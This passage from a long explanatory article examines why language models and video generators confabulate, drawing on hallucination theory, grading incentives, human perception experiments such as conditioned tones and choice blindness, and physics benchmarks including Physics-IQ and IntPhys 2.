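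Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is a smaller rise than the share of single-appearance facts alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the theory's lower bound on hallucination subtracts it. Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5% of the training data to make the models overconfident about those facts. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and in fine-tuned language models it reduced hallucination significantly in six of eight configurations. The coefficients varied so much between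 models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, as its reviewers, so it is not a fully independent test, but it is simple to repeat.

Another debate is whether any model could be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses computability theory to argue that every language model must get something wrong, whatever its design or training data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make such errors as rare as one likes. This is consistent with the singleton bound, which describes models without sufficient data. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that data may never be sufficient, because past examples can't guarantee correct answers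 in an environment that keeps producing new situations. This problem applies to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen as much as to a chatbot.

### Why guessing pays

Later training, after pretraining, could teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too little because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $q$ is above zero.

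A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will, on average, get 10 right and 3,640 wrong. If a test gives one point for each right answer and none for anything else, that model can expect to score 10, while a model that always abstains makes no false statements and scores zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

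OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Developers have since replaced both models, but a 2026 follow-up study in *Nature* makes the same case about grading. Vempala calls the problem "industry-wide" in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*. The proposed remedy is for tests to penalize wrong answers and state the scoring rule openly.

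Training after pretraining often damages a model's calibration. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) attributed such damage to grading that treats "I don't know" as an error. Vempala also said that hallucinations are "inevitable", while OpenAI lists that claim as a misconception because a model can abstain. Both statements can be true if Vempala's is about a model calibrated to limited data and OpenAI's is about what later training could make of that model.

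### A ball in a closed box

The 2025 theorems cover any model that learns a probability distribution from examples, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly allow for data other than text. In a visual example from OpenAI's plain-language account, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs in millions of labelled photos, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, no algorithm could learn to predict them. Neither work analyses video prediction. The example below extends their reasoning with elementary probability and isn't a published theorem.

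A video shows a hand opening a box with a ball inside. The ball is equally likely to be red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta, and nothing visible beforehand indicates which. A model sees the closed box and has to predict the next few seconds.

Suppose first that the model generates one possible future and is perfectly calibrated, so that it shows each colour a sixth of the time. The frames look completely realistic. The ball in them has the right colour with probability

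$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{6}$$

and the model is wrong five times in six. More video wouldn't help, because the model's probabilities are already perfect. Someone could discover its uncertainty by generating 600 futures and finding about 100 of each colour, but a planner that looks at only one of them receives a definite colour with no warning attached.

Under the theorems' definition of an error, this model makes none, because a clip with a red ball is a valid clip of the kind in the training data. The clip is wrong only as a forecast about this particular box, and Kalai and colleagues note that their definition leaves out errors that depend on facts hidden from the model. So the five-in-six figure comes from the hidden colour, not from the singleton bound.

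The bound becomes relevant if the boxes are numbered and each box always holds the same ball. The colour in box 4711 is then an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. Suppose 60% of the openings in a very large training set involve a box that opens only once. About 60% of future openings will then involve a box the model has never seen open, and a calibrated model that always shows a colour will be wrong in $0.6 \times 5/6 = 50\%$ of cases. The theorem's lower bound is only about 20%, because its second term is large when there are just five wrong answers. More video helps in this case because it shows the inside of more boxes.

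Next, suppose developers train the model to output a single picture with the smallest possible squared error. The best prediction for each pixel is the average of its possible values. In standard RGB notation, red is (255, 0, 0), yellow is (255, 255, 0), and so on. The six colours average to grey, (127.5, 127.5, 127.5). A grey ball has half the expected squared error of a ball in any of the six colours, so training favours grey even though no box contains a grey ball.

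When only the ball's colour is uncertain, such averaging produces a sharp picture of a grey ball, which a viewer has no reason to doubt. If the ball's position were uncertain, the ​picture would be blurry, which is how people often describe the result of averaging. Most video generators use diffusion models, which also learn from squared error but apply it to removing noise over many steps. They usually end with one definite colour, though they occasionally blend training examples.

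A latent predictor (JEPA) can avoid both outcomes. If its encoder discards the colour, the prediction contains a ball and a box but no colour that could be wrong. Even an encoder that keeps the colour might not force the predictor to choose one. Suppose the encoder uses six numbers, one per colour, and sets the right one to 1 and the rest to 0. A predictor trained with squared error would then learn to output 1/6 for each, which matches the odds exactly. V-JEPA 2 instead minimizes absolute error, so its best prediction would be the median, which is 0 for every colour. Real encoders don't have to arrange their features so neatly, but the example shows that averaging does less harm in some representations than in pixels.

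But when a language model connected to the predictor is asked about the ball's colour, it has to name one or say that it can't tell. If the example answers in its training nearly always named a colour, it will probably name one too. Right-or-wrong grading rewards this, since "red" scores a sixth of a point on average and "I can't tell, the box is closed" scores nothing.

### What a change of data could and could not fix

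According to the theory, sensory prediction is most likely to reduce confabulation about facts that follow a pattern and appear often in video. Text rarely describes what happens to a full cup when someone tugs the tablecloth, but thousands of filmed spills would let a model learn which outcomes are possible. The judge in the 2025 theorem would then make fewer mistakes, which would lower the minimum error rate the theorem sets for the model.

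Sensory data might also help where a model has the information in a form that is hard to use. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the answer right by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the model rather than to a gap in its data. Spatial relations could be a similar case, since it is hard to work out from a verbal description of a room which objects are behind others.

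The theory sets no such lower limit on errors in statements about a scene the model can see. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a system that can check its answer against the document could filter out the mistakes. The same should hold for a photograph, so better visual training could in principle stop a model from inventing objects in it.

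Video seldom reveals arbitrary facts like a stranger's birthday, and it contains a vast number of others, such as the pattern on a particular mug or the contents of a particular drawer. Most of these probably appear in only one recording. A model that generates full frames must constantly fill in such details, whereas a text model can often leave them out.

Training on different data also doesn't change the incentive to guess, which comes from how answers are scored. A model that understands very well how balls and boxes behave would still score higher by naming a colour for a ball in a closed box than by answering that the ball can't be seen.

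## Do people, who learn from their senses, confabulate?

People are a better test of the argument from animal learning than squirrels are, because people make statements. In experiments, healthy adults report sounds that nobody played and explain choices they never made, which suggests that sensory learning isn't enough to prevent confabulation.

### Perception as a compromise

According to predictive processing, an influential theory of perception, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register. It forms a perception by combining that prediction with the incoming signal, weighting each by its estimated reliability. *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* notes that people rely more on prior knowledge when the evidence is ambiguous. In a loud bar, for example, they use the rest of the sentence to work out a word they barely heard.

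In a simple version, let $\nu$ be the weight of the expectation relative to the signal:

$$\text{perceived} = \frac{\nu \times \text{expected} + \text{sensed}}{\nu + 1}$$

Suppose a listener has learned that a tone of loudness 8 accompanies a certain pattern on a screen. This time the pattern appears without the tone, and the listener's ears register only background noise of loudness 1. A listener who gives the expectation four times as much weight as the sound perceives a loudness of $(4 \times 8 + 1)/5 = 6.6$. A listener with the opposite weights perceives 2.4. If both report a tone whenever the perceived loudness is above 5, only the first reports a tone, though none was played.

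Relying on the expectation is reasonable, because if the pattern has nearly always come with a tone and the room is noisy, the listener will usually be right. When the listener is wrong, it is because they have learned a real regularity. Vision-language models can make a similar mistake when they describe what a picture would normally contain instead of what it contains.

### Hearing tones that nobody played

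In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) produced this mistake in the laboratory. They tested 59 people: 15 with a psychotic illness who heard voices, 14 with such an illness who didn't, 15 who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 with neither voices nor a diagnosis. Each person listened for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. At first the checkerboard usually came with a tone that the listener could just detect. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, more and more checkerboards came with a fainter tone or none at all.

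All four groups sometimes reported a tone when there was only noise. People who heard voices in daily life, whether or not they had an illness, reported these absent tones more often and with more confidence. When Powers and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model to the answers, voice-hearers also had a higher $\nu$. The groups' answers differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that a listener would catch it about a quarter of the time.

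It is hard to know whether people heard these tones or merely said they did. Brain scans suggest that they heard something, because regions that respond to real tones were more active when people falsely reported a tone than when they correctly reported none. But incentives also seem to affect what people report. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which Howells told participants that keeping their jobs depended on correctly judging the colour of a screen while tones played. They reported more false colours than people in a similar experiment without that threat. Howells's results don't show whether participants saw the colours or had just become more willing to report them. Across studies of this kind, the share of participants who had at least one false perception ranges from zero to 95%.

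The link with everyday hallucinations has held up in larger samples. *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022) compared 249 people who hallucinate with 209 who don't, and found that people whose recent hallucinations were more severe made more false reports. Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors*, replaced the tone with a spoken nonsense word such as "dob" and tested 88 people from the general population online. Those prone to hallucinations again reported more words that weren't there. They also needed a louder voice to detect real words, which suggests that a weak signal contributes as well as a strong expectation. It's unlikely that they simply said yes more often, because the procedure lowered the volume after every yes, which would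 have given them a lower threshold.

*Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 447 people, found the same association, though it was small. The researchers paired the tone with pictures of either flowers or spiders. Among people who saw spiders, those with a stronger fear of them tended to report more false tones early on and fewer later, as the pictures stopped predicting tones. Their readiness to say yes changed, rather than their ability to tell a tone from noise. The researchers still think changing expectations explain the pattern better than a change in how people chose to answer.

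Other experiments make it less certain that strong expectations explain who hallucinates. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* found that hearing a clear recording of speech first changed what people made of a distorted version, but the size of this effect was unrelated to how prone they were to hallucinations. When 134 other people listened without knowing that the sounds contained speech, those prone to hearing voices were better at noticing it and remembered more of the hidden words. *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers* found in an online experiment with 100 people that their confidence that they had seen a faint pattern did not depend on whether a cue was valid. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*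 reports that comparisons of patients with schizophrenia and healthy people are also inconsistent, and that some find patients give expectations too little weight. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* suggests that the results may differ because some experiments supply the expectation and others rely on one the listener already has.

This dispute is mostly about why some people are more susceptible than others. But people who had never heard voices also reported tones that weren't there, which matters more for the claim that sensory learning prevents false reports.

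Something similar happens in rodents. In experiments that Fry and colleagues review, animals learned that a tone signalled sugar water. The experimenter then played the tone and gave them a drug that made them ill. The animals later avoided sugar water, although they had never drunk it when given the drug, apparently because the tone had evoked its taste. The effect usually appeared only early in training. With more experience, the animals seemed to distinguish the expected taste from a real one.

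### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

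People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was at most 26% even counting those who mentioned a swap in the interview afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Three raters found the explanations that followed a swap just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others, without knowing which were which.

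Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might be shown a dark-haired one and say they chose her for her dark hair. This describes the photograph accurately but gives a false reason for the choice, and looking at the photograph can't correct that. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile the substituted face didn't have, so they evidently kept some memory of that choice.

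Researchers have found choice blindness in many other settings, including moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. The main objection is that people may notice the swap and not mention it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran the task on a computer, measured people's pupils, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

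With colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and their pupils had widened even at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Of the ten people who never objected during the task, eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them, and nine had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

That is strong evidence that people who don't object sometimes do notice the swap. The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people viewed black-and-white faces and later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. They may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Grassi and colleagues also caution that later identification is an indirect measure, and that their computer task may not match an experiment in which a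 person performs the trick.

Whether or not people noticed the swap, they gave reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. If they didn't notice it, they confabulated in the clinical sense, believing what they said. If they noticed it, they gave the kind of answer the task seemed to require, much as right-or-wrong grading encourages a model to name the colour of a ball it can't see.

### Patients who believe false memories

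Confabulation after brain damage is more severe. Patients feel strongly that their false memories are right and resist correction, as *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes. Some also act on these memories. For example, a retired patient in hospital might try to leave for a job that ended years ago.

Patients who confabulate don't invent a memory every time theirs fails. When asked what they did on 13 March 1985, they answer "I don't know", just as healthy people do, according to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. This counts against an old explanation that patients invent memories to fill embarrassing gaps. It also shows that they can abstain when a question is plainly unanswerable, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked for a birthday it hadn't learned.

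Researchers disagree about what causes confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes one theory, in which spontaneous confabulations are real memories that the patient assigns to the wrong time. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists other theories, which attribute confabulation to a failure to monitor what memory produces or to a wish to preserve a coherent sense of self. The same paper proposes that the brain normally filters thoughts by whether they refer to current reality, and that damage can disable this filter. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* notes that the filter isn't yet an accepted brain function.

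The patients had decades of ordinary experience before the damage, and none of these theories explains their confabulation as a result of learning too little from their senses. If the monitoring or filtering accounts are right, truthful memory also depends on a check that sensory experience alone doesn't provide.

### Is human confabulation rarer or easier to correct?

Sensory learning gives people good expectations about objects. They know roughly where a dropped cup will land, and they see straight away when they are wrong. They get no comparable feedback when they explain why they preferred one face to another, and they can't look at last year's events again to check their memories. The human evidence therefore fits claims (a) and (b), about sensory predictions and visible scenes, better than claim (c), about everything else.

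People may still confabulate less than language models do, which would fit the idea that sensory prediction helps. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* notes that anyone can have false memories, but that researchers associate confabulation mostly with patients. The experiments can't show whether people confabulate less than models, because they use faint sounds and card tricks to provoke errors and don't measure how often people make things up in ordinary conversation. Even a reliably measured low rate could have causes other than the senses, since people also learn from language and others correct them when they are wrong.

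Another possible reply is that people can correct themselves by looking again, and some evidence supports this. In the tone experiments, voice-hearers did no worse than others once the tone was loud enough, and the fear-related effect in Martin and colleagues' study faded as the pictures stopped predicting tones. Grassi and colleagues' participants missed only 7% of swaps altogether when they had distinctive colour photographs and five seconds to look.

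But checking again doesn't always help. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents, and had them taste or smell their supposed choice again before explaining it. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Some may have noticed a switch but been too polite to say so.

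## Do video generators get the physical world right?

Video generators train on sensory data at the largest scale, so they are the most direct test of claim (a), that learning to predict sensory data reduces fabrication in a model's sensory predictions. They have improved a good deal since 2024, but as of late 2026 the best ones still often show events that wouldn't happen in the real world.

### How noise becomes video

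Most leading generators use diffusion or a close relative called flow matching, according to Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*. Flow matching is slightly simpler to write down. Training mixes a compressed clip $X_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$X_t = (1-t)X_0 + t\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the clip is clean and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The model $V_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$, and a prompt or starting image $c$. It then estimates the difference between the noise and the clip, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate:

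$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V_\theta(X_t, t \mid c) - (\epsilon - X_0)\rVert^2$$

During generation, the model removes a little of the estimated difference at each step, often over a few dozen steps.

This loss penalizes bad physics only weakly. If a ball covers 1% of the frame, most of the error comes from walls, lighting and textures. When there is little noise, the ball is still visible in every frame, so the model can restore the clip without knowing how balls move. It has to work out the path only when the noise is heavy. A model can therefore reach a low loss and make very realistic videos while still getting many paths wrong.

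### Copying the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether a diffusion model could learn a physical law from video alone. They trained models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew the law and exactly what the training data contained. In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model saw three frames, which is enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

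With 3 million training videos, the average speed error was 0.012 for balls within the range of sizes and speeds used in training. That is nearly perfect, because even measuring the speed from a real simulator video gives an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. Training a smaller model on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos gave errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 outside the range. The pattern was the same for colliding balls and thrown balls.

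The models seemed to imitate the closest training example. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow and fast balls and then showed it one moving at medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it matched the training data. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball moving right turn round. A third, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball right after the opening frames, and the same happened in all 1,400 tests of this kind. When features conflicted, the models matched colour first, then size, speed and shape.

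The mistake with the red square is an input-faithfulness error, since the opening frames clearly show a square. It also resembles the false tones in the experiments on people, where a learned regularity overrode the signal.

Kang and colleagues got better results when the test recombined familiar parts. In a second simulator, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged 67% of a model's videos of unseen combinations physically implausible when it had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, but the model trained on six combinations produced implausible videos of those six only 3% of the time, so the variety of combinations probably mattered more than the number of videos.

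Even a perfectly trained model couldn't predict some outcomes. If a ball's width is within a pixel of a gap's width, the image doesn't show whether the ball will fit through. As with the ball in the closed box, the model still has to show one outcome or the other.

These were small models trained on cartoons, and the results are two years old. The results are still useful because researchers can be more certain about what was missing from these models' training data than they can be for a model trained on much of the internet's video.

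### Blending two examples

Diffusion models can also produce something halfway between two training examples. A one-dimensional case shows how. Suppose the training data contain only the values 0 and 1, equally often, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has turned one of them into $x$. The best estimate of the original value is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1/2)/\sigma^2}}$$

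When the noise is heavy, an estimate near 0.5 is right, because either original is possible. As the noise shrinks, the estimate should switch abruptly from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes 0.5. At $\sigma = 0.1$, it should be 0.007 for $x = 0.45$ and 0.993 for $x = 0.55$. Neural networks tend to learn a gentler slope. A sample near 0.5 may then stay there, although 0.5 never occurs in the data.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that diffusion models often generate values between nearby clusters of data, or modes. They drew 100 million samples from models trained on one-dimensional data to make these values visible. They define a hallucination as any output $x$ with almost no chance of occurring in reality, $q(x) < \varepsilon$, where $q$ is the distribution of real data.

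Blending can give the right result for something like speed, where real values exist between any two others. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between speeds in their training data, the model filled it in correctly. But blending one cup with two produces an error, because nothing real lies between them. It's unclear how many of the errors in large video generators come from blending, because the clearest demonstrations of it use very simple data.

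The definition also misses many errors that matter to someone using a video as a forecast. If a generated glass slides to a stop when the real one would have tipped over, the video isn't a hallucination under this definition, because some glasses do slide. You need a recording of what the real glass did to find that error.

### Comparing generated videos with recordings

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, made such recordings for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles. A model gets either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a caption that doesn't reveal the outcome, and has to generate the next five seconds. Of the 66 events, 38 involve solid objects and only two involve magnetism,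 as *GEOPHYS* (2026) notes.

The score combines four measures. Three compare where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos, and the fourth compares their pixels. Real events never repeat exactly, so Motamed and colleagues filmed each event twice and set the agreement between the two takes at 100. For example, the areas of movement in two real takes overlapped by 0.678 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model's overlap was 0.204, or 30% of that.

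That model, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 overall. The best model working from a single image, Runway Gen 3, scored 22.8, and the original Sora came last with 10.0. People also rarely judged the generated videos more physically plausible than real ones. In 25 scenes, they chose Runway's video over the real one twice, the video from one version of VideoPoet once, and videos from the other six systems never.

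Sora's videos looked the most real despite its low physics score. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick out the generated video in each pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, though eight systems are too few to rule one out. Sora's physics score is also low partly because it tends to cut to another shot, which is little evidence of how well it models physics.

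Some errors were plainly confabulations. When a burning match was lowered into water, Runway's model made a candle appear and light up. During early testing, Google's Lumiere turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green.

### How much have the scores improved?

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found that part of the problem lay in the test. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong captions, and 59 contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. They corrected these and scored each video separately:

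$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{pix}}}{v_{\text{pix}}}\right) + \sum_{M} \min\left(1, \frac{v_M}{r_M}\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ compares the generated video with the real one and $r$ compares the two real takes. The sum covers the three measures of movement, and the pixel term is inverted because a smaller pixel error is better. A model could score 40 by being partly right about every video, so the score isn't the percentage of videos that are right.

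The table gives results on the corrected benchmark, from Rädsch and colleagues and from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026).

| Model | From one image | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super (64 billion parameters) | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (16 billion parameters) | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 32.7 | 33.3 |
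| Magi-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – |

These scores aren't comparable with the original ones, but Rädsch and colleagues also applied the original scoring to newer models. The best model working from a single image, Wan 2.2, scored 35.4, compared with 22.8 for the best such model in the first study. One run of Sora 2 in October 2025 reached 42.8. These scores are 55% and 88% higher than 22.8, but still well below the level of a second real take.

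Not all of the change in scores reflects how well the models handle physics. With the same original captions, Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 12.7 in April 2026. Better captions raised the April score to 25.3, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. When Wan 2.2 was asked to show a rubber duck sitting on a table, it added a hand that touched the duck. The hand didn't appear with a caption specifying that the scene contained only what was described.

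The Cosmos 3 scores in the table also depend on captions expanded by the language model Claude Opus 5. With its ordinary captions and settings, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 30.2 instead of 37.3. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have predicted the fall or merely followed a prompt that mentioned it. The Physics-IQ captions are meant to avoid this problem by describing only the setup.

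Other sources are more positive. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes Sora 2, Veo 3 and other recent models as markedly better than those in the first Physics-IQ study. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Veo 3 generated a basketball bouncing downstairs in keeping with gravity and momentum. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five kinds of physical error it avoids, such as objects floating or passing through each other. Cosmos 3 Nano averages 4.5 out of 5, and Kling, a 2024 model, already scored 4.8.

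One kind of benchmark tests whether a video obeys physical laws, and the other tests whether it shows what actually happened. A video in which the dominoes stop one short of the duck could obey all five laws and still be wrong about what these dominoes did. For entertainment, the score for obeying physical laws matters more. For a planner, a physically possible but wrong outcome may be worse than an absurd one, because it is harder to notice.

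Physics-IQ can also be too strict, because it treats one recording as the right answer and may mark down a different outcome that was equally possible. *PVBench* (2026) points out that Physics-IQ's measures of movement are only proxies for physics, and that most alternatives rely on coarse judgments by people or vision-language models. It proposes extracting physical quantities from the videos and checking them against physical laws.

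### Can a model recognize an impossible event?

Latent predictors such as V-JEPA don't generate images, so researchers test them with a method borrowed from studies of babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. The researchers show the model a video, measure how far its predicted features are from the features of what came next, and treat a large distance as surprise. If the model has learned that objects don't vanish, its prediction error should be higher when an object in the video vanishes.

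*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) found that V-JEPA did about as well as people, or better, on IntPhys, a benchmark of physically possible and impossible videos. Nobody had taught the model the rules or labelled any videos as impossible. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn physical regularities from prediction alone.

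IntPhys has plain scenes and a fixed camera. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that go out of view for longer. Its 1,416 videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries on. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by preferring one motion.

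| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B (an earlier Cosmos model) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did far better than the model that predicts pixels on the easier benchmark, which supports LeCun's preference for predicting features. But every model scored close to 50% on the harder benchmark. Most of these figures are each model's best result over several settings, so they slightly overstate typical performance.

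Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, question whether the prediction error measures surprise at all. In their main test, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, in both settings. That is the correct result for the opening, where nothing could stop the ball, but the wrong one for the platform, where the ball had to pass through solid material to keep falling. Stopping seems to have been harder for the model to predict than falling, whether or not there was something to stop the ball.

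They also chose a cut-off on separate videos and flagged anything above it as impossible. This method was right 53.9% of the time, weighting possible and impossible events equally, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones. In other tests with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, repeating a single frame raised the error, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture, and changing the colours throughout a video lowered it.

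V-JEPA 2's features still contained some physical information. A simple classifier trained on them distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for a classifier trained on features from a model that learned to reconstruct pixels. The advantage is real but small, and the two models differ in more than their training task.

V-JEPA 2's successor, V-JEPA 2.1, doesn't seem to be much better at prediction. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* that it scored 38.4 at anticipating people's next actions in kitchen videos, against 39.7 for V-JEPA 2 and 45.5 for their own model. They argue that V-JEPA learns mostly to fill in hidden parts of a clip from what surrounds them, and they instead trained their model to predict the features of the next frame from earlier frames only. Anticipating that someone will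 pick up a knife is a different skill from noticing that the knife has passed through the table, so these scores don't show how well a model would do on IntPhys 2.

### Why detection doesn't prevent invention

V-JEPA can detect a violation of physics in a simple scene, while a video generator trained on similar footage produces one. Both can happen because detection is the easier task. In a paired test, the detector has both videos in full and only has to give the impossible one a higher error. A generator has to get everything right for five seconds, with no second video for comparison. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a model that can recognize valid outputs may still generate invalid ones.

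Detecting physical errors improves a system's videos only if the system uses the result, for example by generating several videos and keeping the one that V-JEPA 2 predicts most accurately. At the time of Rädsch and colleagues' audit, a method that did this had the highest score on the original Physics-IQ scale, 62.6. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports a smaller gain on the corrected benchmark, where choosing among ten videos from a modified Cosmos 2.5 raised its score from 33.7 to 37.7.

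Selection can't add an outcome that the generator never produces. If each of ten videos independently has a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), but none will be if the generator always makes the same mistake. How well the method works is also a little surprising, given how poorly V-JEPA 2 does on IntPhys 2. Perhaps the method mainly rejects videos with cruder faults that Physics-IQ also penalizes, such as a moving camera or an object that appears from nowhere.

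Another way is to put the prediction inside the generator. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* describes a generator that receives V-JEPA's forecast of the scene's features in a set of extra slots. Training pushes those slots towards the features of what really happened. This added only 0.45% to Cosmos 3 Nano's parameters and raised its score from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above that of a model four times its size. The researchers also trained it on more physics videos, but in a control with a smaller Wan model, the extra videos alone made little difference.

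This is the closest thing here to a controlled test of claim (a), and the result favours adding latent prediction to pixel generation. But at a score of 43.6, the videos still contain a lot of invented physics.

### Will scale fix it?

Optimists argue that predicting video very well requires learning physics, so bigger models and more footage should eventually fix the physical errors. The Cosmos 3 family gives this some support. Starting from a single image, its three sizes score 32.7, 37.3 and 42.7, from smallest to largest. Larger latent predictors also tend to do better on the easier tests of surprise, as *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found for a related design called SALT.

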